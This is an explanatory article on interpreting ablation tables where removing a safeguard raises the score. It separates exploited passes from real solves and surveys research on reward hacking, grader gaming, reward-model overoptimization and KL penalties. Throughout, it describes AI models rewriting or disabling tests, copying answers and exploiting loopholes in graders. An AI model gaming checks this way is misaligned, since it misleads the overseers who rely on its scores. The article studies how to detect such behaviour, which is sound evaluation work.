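# Ablation tables in which removing a safeguard raises the score: how to read and report them

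## What an ablation table shows, and how it can mislead

In machine learning, an ablation is an experiment that removes or switches off one part of a system and holds the rest fixed, to see what that part does. An ablation table compares the full system with versions that each lack something. Researchers use such tables to try to identify which of a new system's parts caused its improvement over an older one.

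Usually the full system scores highest, and removing any part lowers the score by a few points. Sometimes a version with a part missing scores highest, which is hard to interpret when that part is a safeguard. A safeguard is any part meant to prevent unwanted behaviour, such as a training penalty, a monitor that watches a model's actions, a sealed test environment or a filter on a released model. Removing it may have let the system use real ability that the safeguard was limiting. It may also have let the system earn points through the behaviour the safeguard was meant to prevent. Either effect can raise the score, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

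### Rows, columns and bold type

Each row of an ablation table stands for one version of the system, and each column of figures for one measurement. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of benchmarks that tests AI agents on research chores, contains a small specimen. The agent receives a draft table for a machine learning paper and has to write a paragraph on what it shows:

| Version | Module A | Module B | Module C | Accuracy |
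|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | no | no | 61.2 |
| Baseline + A | yes | no | no | 66.2 |
| Baseline + A + B | yes | yes | no | 67.2 |
| Baseline + A + B + C | yes | yes | yes | 67.7 |

Accuracy rises by 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points from top to bottom, so module A accounts for most of the 6.5-point gain. Module C adds half a point when A and B are already in place. The table has no row for C alone, so C might add more by itself, or nothing.

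Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for new researchers, calls this design add-one-in. The alternatives are leave-one-out, which removes one part at a time from the full system, and the component swap, which replaces a part with something simpler. Leave-one-out is the natural choice for a safeguard. Researchers run the full system, then run it again with the safeguard off.

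An ablation isolates the effect of removing a safeguard only if everything else stays fixed. Krishnamachari asks for the same random seeds and test conditions in the ablation as in the main result, with confidence intervals, and warns against ablations run on a single seed at a single setting. For AI agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, there is a lot to hold fixed. It includes the harness, which is the software around the model in a test, with its tools, permissions, prompts, time limits and grader. If switching off a monitor also gives the agent more time per task, the row combines two changes, and readers can't tell which one affected the score. Some safeguards are part of the harness, such as a permission setting that keeps the agent out of the folder with the answers. Removing one of these changes the test as well as the system being tested.

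Authors conventionally print the best figure in a column in bold. *Naive Automated Machine Learning* (2021) does this and also underlines any entry that a statistical test cannot distinguish from the best or that differs from it by less than 0.01. A table that uses only bold leaves this information out. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (2025) reviews programs that compile rankings from published papers, including one from 2019 that located the best score in a table by looking for boldface.

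The figure in bold is often the headline metric, the single number by which a paper, launch post or leaderboard ranks systems. Oh (2026), in *Position*, reports that the share of papers at major AI conferences with "state-of-the-art" in the abstract often exceeds 30%. Oh also checked ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the one with the better average failed at least one of three fairly lenient tests: a gap of meaningful size, wins on most tasks, and a lead that survives the loss of a few datasets. These tests address the risk of reading too much into an average. When a safeguard has been removed, the first question is whether the system earned the points in that average at all.

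### Where the practice came from

Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers remove or damage a region of a brain to find out what it does. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) mentions the fruit fly's nervous system among the subjects. According to Hütten, Hölken and colleagues in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, extended the term to technical systems. The rationale was that even a system's engineers often do not know what each part contributes.

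Langley (1988), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, recommended the same procedure under the name "lesions", in which researchers run a learning system with and without a component and measure the difference. Langley wrote that a component that does not aid the learning "can be safely omitted". That is sound advice for a component whose only purpose is to improve performance. A reader who applies it to a safeguard will discard the safeguard for failing to improve performance, which it was not built to do.

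Thirty years later, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that too few authors ran ablations. Papers that propose many changes at once without testing them separately lead readers to believe that all the changes are necessary, when sometimes a single change accounts for the whole improvement. In one of their examples, researchers had credited a series of published gains to ingenious network designs. A later comparison showed that the gains came from better tuning of the training settings, and with equal tuning a nearly unmodified design from 1997 topped the leaderboard.

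Lipton and Steinhardt called ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and recommended combining it with error analysis and robustness checks. They also conceded an exception, the 2012 paper that made neural networks prominent in image recognition. It had no ablations, and several of its techniques later turned out to be unnecessary, but they thought the result was so large and the runs so expensive that waiting for the extra experiments was perhaps not worth it.

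Reviewers have since come to expect ablations. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) found that nearly half of all submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, from 2023 to 2025 had at least one review that mentioned them. In a sample of 50 papers whose reviewers had proposed a missing ablation, 41 were revised to include it. The term has also broadened to cover modifying a component as well as removing one. Of the 230 published ablations collected for *AblationBench*, 41% removed a component and 59% modified one.

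Hütten and colleagues observe that researchers often run ablations after the fact to justify a design they have already chosen. A row in which the system does better without one of its parts weakens that justification, and the easiest responses are to omit the row or remove the part. Omitted rows are a common enough worry that *Act As a Real Researcher* includes a task in which an agent searches 150 experiment logs for missing configurations and judges whether their absence amounts to cherry-picking. Removing the part may do harm if it was a safeguard rather than a useless component.

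### When the score and the goal come apart

A removal can raise one measurement and lower another without any misconduct. Hütten and colleagues studied DETR, a neural network that names the objects in a photograph and draws a box around each one, and they scored the two abilities separately. They set 30% of the weights to zero in the component that feeds image information into the network's final stages. They did this one layer block at a time, with 100 random selections of weights for each setting. Naming improved whichever block they damaged, by up to 1.3 points, while box placement mostly got worse. Anyone who saw only the naming scores would conclude that the damaged network was the better detector.

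If naming were the only measure of detection, the damaged network would be a degenerate variant, meaning a version that scores well on a metric but has lost the property the metric should track. Here the cause was an accident of the network's structure. AI agents add another cause, reward hacking, which means getting a high score or reward by exploiting how it is computed instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures this in agents with tools. The opportunities for it are in the task set-up, the harness and the code that parses an agent's output, and agents find them through normal exploration while working on the task.

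The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards institute, sorts the cases in its own test logs into two groups. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. For example, models have found walkthroughs of hacking exercises online and have looked up a later version of the code they were supposed to repair. In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for example by disabling the checks in a program or adding logic that serves only to pass the tests.

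An attempt of this kind affects the score only if it works. An exploited pass is a run that the grader marks as passed although the agent did not solve the task by permitted means. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repair tasks, also distinguishes attempts from successes. A judge model gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A run that scores 0.85 or above counts as an exploit, and as a "successful exploit" only if it also received the reward.

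### An example on 200 tasks

In this hypothetical example, a team tests a coding agent on 200 programming tasks, running each task once with a safeguard and then once without it. The safeguard is a permission setting that blocks the agent from the folder where the grader keeps its tests. Nothing else changes between the two sets of runs.

The pass rate is the share of runs that the grader accepts, and the solve rate is the share left after excluding exploited passes. With the safeguard, 120 runs pass, 2 of them exploited. In those 2, the agent may have guessed what the tests would check and written code for those cases only. Without the safeguard, 136 runs pass, 30 of them exploited.

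| Version | Pass rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard | 60% (120 of 200) | **59%** (118 of 200) |
| Without the safeguard | **68%** (136 of 200) | 53% (106 of 200) |

Delete the last column and the table is an ordinary ablation result in which a component costs the system eight points. Langley's rule would have the team remove it. The last column reverses the choice: without the block, the agent solves twelve fewer tasks by permitted means. Since every pass is either a solved task or an exploited pass, the change in the pass rate is the sum of two other changes:

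change in pass rate = change in solve rate + change in exploited share

+8 points = −6 points + 14 points

The share of runs that pass by using an exploit rises from 1% to 15%, which more than offsets the drop in honest solutions. The agent may have taken the shortcut on some tasks it could have solved, so the lower solve rate does not prove that it became less able. The distinction matters little to someone who wants working programs, since the programs from those runs passed without solving the task.

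Two hundred runs is also a small sample. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the pass rate is about −1 to +17 points, and for the solve rate about −16 to +4, so either change could be due to chance. The interval for the change in the exploited share is roughly 9 to 19 points, which makes it the best supported of the three findings, but a pass-rate table omits it. Comparing the two versions task by task, as Krishnamachari advises where the design allows it, would probably narrow all three intervals.

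The count of exploited passes can also be wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) points out that evaluators often find reward hacking by having a language model read an agent's reasoning after the run, and such a judge can flag honest runs or miss hacked ones. In the example, the two solve rates would tie if 12 of the 30 flagged runs were honest. A judge that raised that many false alarms would be a poor one, but readers can only do this calculation if the authors publish the count.

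Some papers print both columns. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports two pass rates for four open models trained on programming tasks with a leaky grader, meaning one that a model could fool. The first rate comes from that grader, and the second comes from a strict grader used only for auditing and never for the reward.

The team in the example could have set a guardrail metric in advance. This is a second measurement that must not worsen by more than a stated margin, whatever happens to the headline metric. The statistical model for this is the non-inferiority test. Krishnamachari explains that researchers using this test choose the largest loss they would tolerate before they see any data, then check that the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. If the team had allowed the exploited share to rise by at most one point, the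 version without the safeguard would have failed by a wide margin, regardless of its 68% score.

Most readers of an ablation table get no such margin or second column. They see only that a system scored higher with its safeguard removed. If the experiment was clean and the gap is larger than chance would produce, they can conclude that the safeguard was lowering the score. They can't tell from the pass rate whether it did so by preventing useful work or by preventing exploited passes.

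## Why removing a safeguard tends to raise the score

According to optimization theory, if training or search has found the best-scoring behaviour available, removing a safeguard can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. This is true whether the safeguard was preventing fraud or useful work.

### Two results about the best attainable score

Some safeguards are hard constraints, such as a sealed test environment that keeps the answers out of reach. Let A be the set of behaviours open to the system with the constraint in place, and B the set without it. Lifting the constraint only adds behaviours, so everything in A is also in B. If S(x) is the score of behaviour x, the best behaviour in A is still available in B, and therefore

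max of S over B ≥ max of S over A.

Suppose an agent can score 60 by solving tasks, 40 by guessing and 95 by copying from the answer folder. Unblocking the folder raises its best score from 60 to 95. If copying scored only 50, the best score would stay at 60. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, states the same result for language models, where loosening the limit on how far optimization may move a model from its starting behaviour never lowers the best attainable score.

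Other safeguards are penalties. Developers can penalize a model in training for mixing languages, for example, or for actions that a monitor flags. Let C(x) measure the unwanted behaviour and let training maximize S(x) − λC(x), where λ is the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes, so the optimum x₀ is the behaviour with the highest S of all. Its score is then at least as high as that of the optimum at any λ above 0:

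S(x₀) ≥ S(x_λ).

A slightly longer argument covers any change of weight. Take two weights λ₁ < λ₂ with optima x₁ and x₂. Each optimum is the best behaviour at its own weight, so

S(x₁) − λ₁C(x₁) ≥ S(x₂) − λ₁C(x₂)

S(x₂) − λ₂C(x₂) ≥ S(x₁) − λ₂C(x₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the scores and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(C(x₁) − C(x₂)) ≥ 0, so C(x₁) ≥ C(x₂). Substituting this into the upper line gives S(x₁) − S(x₂) ≥ λ₁(C(x₁) − C(x₂)) ≥ 0. A lighter penalty therefore gives a score at least as high, with at least as much of the unwanted behaviour. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University prove the same lemmas for minimization problems.

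Neither proof depends on what C measures. A penalty on the letter "e" could lower the best attainable score just as a penalty on cheating could, so a higher score at λ = 0 doesn't show that the penalty was bad.

### Why real training can break the pattern

Both results compare optima, but real training seldom reaches one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of imperfect rewards, lists known reasons training stalls: rewards that come too rarely in long tasks, a model that has become almost deterministic and no longer tries alternatives, and rewards that barely differ between outputs. Reward errors can slow learning even when they leave the ranking of behaviours unchanged.

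Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, produced a stall of this kind. They trained a language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which facts about a request determined each decision, and use them to measure the true quality of every explanation. When they reduced the reward to a check on the word "allow" or "block", almost every output received the maximum reward within a few steps. The training method learns from differences in reward between outputs for the same request, and in 137 of 150 steps there were none. Explanation quality fell slightly, from 0.731 to 0.714, while two runs with the full reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

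The reduced reward was at its ceiling, as the theory predicts, but the model had stopped learning. A safeguard that makes outputs easier to tell apart can keep the model learning, and removing it could lower the trained system's score. A larger set of behaviours is also harder to search, and Wahi points out that the search may miss a solution that a more structured method finds quickly.

Both results also depend on a team reporting the same score it trains on. Many teams train against one set of tests and report scores on another. In that case, removing a penalty that keeps the model from exploiting the training tests may lower the reported score.

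### Splitting the change in score

When the score rises, the next step is to find out what the increase consists of. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies models that learn from an automatic checker's verdicts, and divides the share of outputs that the checker accepts into a correct part and an exploited part. Applying this to two rows of an ablation table gives the split from the 200-task example, in which the change in score is the change in real performance plus the change in exploitation. This split assumes that the checker never rejects correct work. If the checker does, any increase in correct but rejected outputs has to be subtracted from the sum. For example, if a filter adds a warning to each answer and the grader can't parse the longer text, the score falls although the system is as able as before. Removing the filter then raises the score because the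 grader can parse the answers again.

Moya and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which training raises the score while correctness falls. Let p be the accepted share of all outputs and q the exploited share of those accepted, with a dot for the rate of change:

p·q̇ > (1 − q)·ṗ

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards exploits, and the right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more outputs. Between two rows of a table, real performance falls when exploited passes grow by more than the score does, as they did in the 200-task example.

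The checker's own logs cannot supply this split between correct outputs and exploits. With the same checker, there could be one case where every accepted output is correct and another where some are exploits. The checker returns the same rewards in both cases, so training proceeds the same way and leaves the same records. A monitor that uses only those records will therefore raise its alarm equally often in both. The proof covers records with no information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts, so a person who knows the task can still tell the cases apart by reading the outputs, which Moya and colleagues call an audit.

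In their experiment, a small language model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, but the checker compared only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct. An audit for an ablation table can be less extensive, because a random sample of passes is enough to estimate the share that exploited the checker.

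### Four explanations and how to test them

A score can rise without the safeguard for four reasons, and several can apply at once. The extra points may be exploited passes. There may be a real tradeoff between safety and performance, where the system solves more tasks by permitted means without the safeguard and no equally protective safeguard would allow those gains. For example, a monitor that has to read each action before it takes effect may use up time that the agent needs. The safeguard may overblock, stopping legitimate work along with the behaviour it targets, as when a filter against attack code also blocks the repair of a security hole. Finally, the difference in score may be noise, meaning that the two versions do not really differ.

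Three tests, in order of effort, separate them:

| Explanation | Repeat both versions with new seeds | Audit the passes | Narrow the safeguard and rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gap shrinks towards zero or changes sign | Not needed | Not needed |
| Exploitation | Gap remains | Gap disappears or reverses | Not needed |
| Overblocking | Gap remains | Gap remains | Score recovers, exploited share does not rise |
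| Real cost of safety | Gap remains | Gap remains | Score recovers only if protection weakens |

Repeating the runs comes first because it needs no judgement about individual runs. Arunkumar and colleagues trained two runs with the full reward that differed only in the seed, and their scores ended 0.067 apart. They also trained with a coarser checker that could not distinguish between related facts about a request. One such run reached 0.844, slightly above the lower of the two full-reward runs, and another reached 0.806. A table with one run per row could therefore have shown the coarser checker scoring higher. Repetition can't rule out exploitation, however, because a reliable exploit will raise the score each time.

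For the audit, the team rescores the same runs with a stricter grader or human reviewers, then compares solve rates with and without the safeguard. The audit is independent only if nobody has used its results to train the system or to choose between versions. If the solve rate is no higher without the safeguard than with it, the safeguard did not reduce useful work overall.

If the gap survives, the team should find the tasks that the system solved by permitted means only with the safeguard off, and check the safeguard's log for what it stopped on those tasks when it was on. If it stopped permitted actions, a narrower rule should recover the points without letting exploits back in. If narrowing fails, the remaining explanation is a real trade-off between safety and performance. This is the hardest of the four explanations to establish, because somebody may later find a more precise safeguard.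 A paper can show that every safeguard tested reduced legitimate performance, but that is a weaker claim than that any safeguard would.

### When a score is open to exploitation

Theory can also say when exploitation is possible in the first place. It distinguishes the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which is what they can compute. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if two policies exist that the rewards rank in opposite order. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward of policy π. The pair is hackable if, for some π and π′,

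J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, and each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values the second result twice as much. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse result above a better one. Leaving something out of a score can therefore be harmless, but a small change in what is left out can make it harmful.

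Their main theorem implies that few omissions are harmless. If a system may use any policy, including any randomized one, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The argument is easiest when a policy can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two other policies, then follow the chosen one throughout. Suppose one policy is best on both measures and another is worst on both. (If no such policies exist, the pair is already hackable.) Mixtures of these two cover every value in between, so any other policy matches one mixture on true reward and one on proxy reward. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one measure and loses on the other, which makes the pair hackable. For an unhackable proxy, the two mixtures must therefore be the same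 for every policy, so both rewards rank the policies identically.

With a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting the available policies or by limiting optimization. Hard constraints limit the policies and penalties can limit optimization, so removing a safeguard moves the system towards the case in which almost no proxy is safe.

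The theorem is a limited guide to any single table because it establishes only that a reversal exists somewhere among the policies, and training may never come near it. The definition also counts reversals that no search for a high proxy reward would find, and Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical threshold, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy. In an ablation, the version with the safeguard is a natural base policy.

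### How the true reward peaks and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimization continues. They used GPT-3 models and reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. One large reward model stood in for human judgement, and its output counted as the true reward. Smaller reward models, trained on labels from the large one, served as proxies. The researchers then optimized against the proxies separately by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, and by best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

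They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. With d for its square root, the gain in true reward followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets the rate at which exploiting the proxy's errors erodes it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, and returns to zero at d = 4. The proxy reward kept rising after the true reward peaked. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard against this, had about the same effect on true reward as stopping the training earlier.

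These measurements are now dated. The "true" reward was itself a model, all experiments used one type of task, and Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Later work has upheld the basic finding and filled in several gaps.

One gap was the amount of data used to train the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of human comparisons in the proxy's training data. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. Once K passes log M, loosening the limit on optimization can still raise the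 proxy reward, but the data can't support a further gain in true reward.

Programming tasks show a steeper collapse. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on incomplete tests with three known loopholes. The pass rate on those tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. When they switched a partly trained model to the complete tests, its exploitation rate dropped from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. After they switched it back, the rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

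They also closed the three loopholes two at a time. Exploitation of the remaining one still reached between 49% and 61% of outputs, compared with about 65% when all three were open. An ablation that reopens one loophole among several may therefore barely change the score because the agent is already exploiting another, so a flat score doesn't prove that a system isn't cheating.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured quality exactly, so they could see which errors in a proxy do damage. In one variant, they removed the reward's penalty for irrelevant reasons, a safeguard against padding, and the model learned to cite more and more facts. Its training reward ended at 0.974, but its true quality ended at 0.692, well below the 0.838 and 0.905 of the full reward. Other flawed checkers, including a language model judge, did no measurable harm because they mostly ranked better explanations above worse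 ones. In 10 further runs with a related checker that also rewarded padding, the damage appeared every time and exceeded two standard errors in 7 runs, though its size varied too much to predict.

### Choosing the best of many versions

A team can get the same effect without training on the headline metric. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning produced similar curves of true reward against proxy reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value the most.

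Wahi gives a small example with five possible outputs. The one with the top score of 1.00 has a true quality of only 0.10, and it turns up in 0.5% of draws. The best output has a quality of 0.90 and a score of 0.80. Calculating the averages for several values of n gives:

| Outputs drawn | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
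| 8 | 0.78 | **0.68** |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | **1.00** | 0.10 |

With up to eight draws, selection mostly picks better outputs. With more draws, it increasingly picks the rare output whose score is too high, and after a thousand draws it almost always does, even though nothing in the system has learned anything.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible curves for true quality: steadily rising, steadily falling, rising then falling, and falling then rising. Their theorem says that the curve turns at most once, but this requires the extra condition that true quality itself turns at most once as the score goes up. Suppose four outputs, in ascending order of score, have qualities of 0, 1, 0 and 1 and probabilities of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%. Picking the highest-scoring draw then gives an average quality of 0.09 for one draw, 0.72 for 20, 0.31 for 300 and 0.99 for 5,000. A team that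 has seen quality fall once can't assume that it will keep falling, or that a recovery will last.

Developers who try many versions of a system and keep the one with the highest headline metric are doing best-of-n with versions in place of outputs. Part of what they select is luck. If ten versions all have a true pass rate of 60% and each runs on its own 200 tasks, the best of them will score about 65% on average. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the general case, in which the score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise:

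expected true lead = observed lead × V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

Both leads are measured from the average version's score, and V stands for variance. With 200 tasks and pass rates near 60%, the noise in a version's score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, an observed lead of 8 points corresponds to a true lead of about 2 points.

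The other part is exploitation, and adding more tasks won't remove it. Versions without a safeguard add high-scoring exploits to the pool, and a rule that keeps the top score will favour them even if nobody meant to drop the safeguard. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic search revised a model's instructions and kept the revisions that scored well. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge model preferred. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at its job, identifying defects, did not change.

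## Safeguards in training: penalties, constraints and monitors

As safeguards, developers can add a penalty to the reward a model learns from, limit how far training may change the model, or have a monitor inspect its outputs during training.

### A reward for staying in one language

Rewarding a language model only for its final answers does nothing to keep its reasoning readable. An earlier version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the extra reward the company added in response, which equals the fraction of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. A chain of 1,000 words with 900 in the target language adds 0.9 to the rest of the reward.

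DeepSeek trained a smaller model of 7 billion parameters with and without this reward to test its effect. The share of words in the target language stayed stable with the reward but gradually fell during training without it. Results in mathematics were comparable, and results in coding were a little worse with the reward. DeepSeek called this "a slight degradation in model performance" and kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read. The main text mentions the degradation where it introduces the reward, so readers don't have to find it in the appendix.

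Exploitation is an unlikely explanation for the extra coding points, since switching languages does not make incorrect code pass its tests. The remaining explanations are a real trade-off, overblocking and noise. Overblocking is plausible because the reward counts words and might treat an English technical term in Chinese reasoning the same as a mid-sentence change of language. A rerun with a narrower rule could test this. DeepSeek does not describe one, and reports neither the size of the loss in points nor any repeat runs, so all three explanations remain open. The result also comes from the 7-billion-parameter model, and the loss for the full-size R1 could be larger or smaller.

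### The KL penalty

Rules can check a mathematical answer but not the helpfulness of an essay, so for general questions DeepSeek also trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. A figure in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declines. DeepSeek attributes this to the language model learning to exploit biases in the reward model. To limit the problem, the company used preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

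An older safeguard against the same problem is the KL penalty, which charges a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. A reward model learns from examples, and the further a language model's outputs move from anything like those examples, the less reliable the reward model's scores become. The penalty is meant to keep training in the region where the scores can still be trusted. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the charge on an output is

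D = r − log r − 1, where r = (probability under the reference) / (probability under the trained model).

If both models give the output the same probability, r is 1 and D is zero. The average of D over the trained model's own outputs equals the KL divergence between the two models. Training subtracts βD from the objective it maximizes, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. Their rewards come from a rule or a set of tests, and a rule that compares a final answer with the known one stays as reliable when the model's style changes. Learning to reason at length also requires a model to move far from its starting point, which the penalty discourages. In practice, the reference model takes up memory and computing time throughout training. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a training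 objective with no KL term for its mathematics models.

DeepSeek kept the penalty but made it weak, with β at 0.001. If training has made an output a million times more likely than it was under the reference model, the formula above gives a D of about 12.8 and a penalty of about 0.013. DeepSeek's training method scores each output by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average for the same question. If half the outputs succeed, each success scores +1, and the penalty is about 1% of that. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the 10,400 steps of R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Because the reference keeps changing, the penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how far it ends up from its starting point.

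Whether the evidence supports removing the penalty depends on where the reward comes from. For learned reward models, the results of Gao and colleagues suggest that a team could drop the penalty and stop training sooner. When the reward comes from rules and tests, the case for dropping it assumes that the grader is hard to fool. The two studies of programming tasks below both used β = 0.001 with graders that had loopholes, and the models learned to exploit them. Both studies kept β the same across the runs they compared, so their tables show that a penalty this weak did not prevent hacking, but they do not show what effect it had.

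Gan and colleagues relied on a constraint aimed at one exploit. They wanted a model to answer easy questions directly and think at length only about hard ones, so they gave 2 points for a correct direct answer and 1 point for a correct answer after thinking. A model can get the higher reward and still benefit from thinking by declaring its thinking finished at the start and then thinking anyway. In an earlier system that did not guard against this, "direct" answers to a set of competition problems averaged 10,845 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while answers with open thinking averaged 11,976.

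A single length limit for all questions works poorly, because thinking about an easy question can take fewer tokens than a direct answer to a hard one. Gan and colleagues therefore set the limit for each question at twice the average length of the final write-up in answers that used thinking. If the write-ups average 400 tokens, the limit is 800, so a correct direct answer of 700 tokens earns 2 points and one of 900 tokens gets −2. Signs of this exploit then appeared in fewer than 10% of direct answers on every test set. The trained models also used about half as many tokens as the models they started from and were more accurate. That comparison covers the whole training method, so the limit may account for only part of the gain.

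### Measuring ability with the loophole closed

Some researchers leave a loophole in the grader on purpose to count how often a model uses it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained small language models on LeetCode programming problems and gave the models write access to the function that runs the tests. A model could earn the full reward by solving the problem or by rewriting the tests so that any code would pass.

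Wu and Tang then measured each trained model under two conditions. They counted hacks with the write access still in place, because a model can only show whether it cheats when cheating is possible. They counted solved problems with the write access removed, so that no point in that column could come from tampering. They also repeated the training without the loophole, to see what each safeguard costs when there is nothing to guard against. These are the results for Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters:

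| Safeguard during training | Hack rate after training with the loophole | Solved after training with the loophole | Solved after training without the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | **15.2%** |
| Blocking | 72.3% | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Subtraction | 64.8% | 4.2% | 12.7% |
| Judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 15.0% |
| Scaling | **24.9%** | **12.0%** | 15.0% |

The judge is another language model that reads each attempt and triggers a penalty if it seems to exploit the grader. The other three safeguards use a shortcut score. To build it, Wu and Tang compared a model's internal activations on pairs of sentences, one about gaming a measure and one about doing the task properly. Blocking removes the shortcut component from the activations while the model writes. Subtraction and scaling both lower the reward of attempts with an above-average shortcut score, the first by deducting from the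 reward and the second by multiplying it by a factor.

With the loophole open, the unprotected model solved a tenth as many problems as the one with scaling. It had mostly learned to write fake tests on LeetCode problems, but it could still program. It solved 57.3% of the problems in HumanEval, an easier public test, compared with 68.2% after training without the loophole. A team that ran the ablation only on a sound grader would have just the results in the last column and would conclude that the safeguards were at best useless.

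Wu and Tang conclude that all the safeguards leave coding ability intact when there is no loophole. The figures support this for the judge and scaling, which scored within 0.2 points of the unprotected model. Blocking and subtraction each lost about 2.5 points, a sixth of the total score, which Wu and Tang attribute to sampling variance. They may be right, since the standard error at this score would be about 2.5 points on a test of 200 problems, but they report no confidence intervals in their tables.

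The strength of a penalty can decide the result of an ablation, so a team that tests only a weak penalty might dismiss a safeguard that works at a higher strength. Scaling multiplies the reward by 1 − ασ(z), where z is how many standard deviations an attempt's shortcut score lies above its group's average and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. A successful hack gets 3.5 points before scaling, and honest code that runs but fails the tests gets 0.5. For a hack with z = 1, setting α to 1 leaves 0.94 points, which is still more than the honest code gets. Setting α to 2 lowers the hack's reward to −1.6. This probably explains why the hack rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% between those two settings and changed little beyond them.

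Wu and Tang chose α = 2 after comparing several values on Phi-4-mini, so some of the advantage in the table may come from selection. Results on other models suggest that most of the advantage is real. With the same setting, Qwen3-8B's hack rate fell from 75.2% to 16.0%, and its share of solved problems rose from 14.0% to 24.5%.

How much a safeguard appears to help also depends on the length of training and the difficulty of the tasks. In the unprotected runs, models tried to rewrite the tests within the first ten steps, but mostly failed because their code could not pass the tests they had written. They then tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, when they went back to tampering, this time with tests that only printed results. An ablation that stopped at step 20 would have shown little hacking for the safeguard to prevent. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back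 to hacking, so the safeguard would have appeared to do nothing there.

### Counting the runs that turn to hacking

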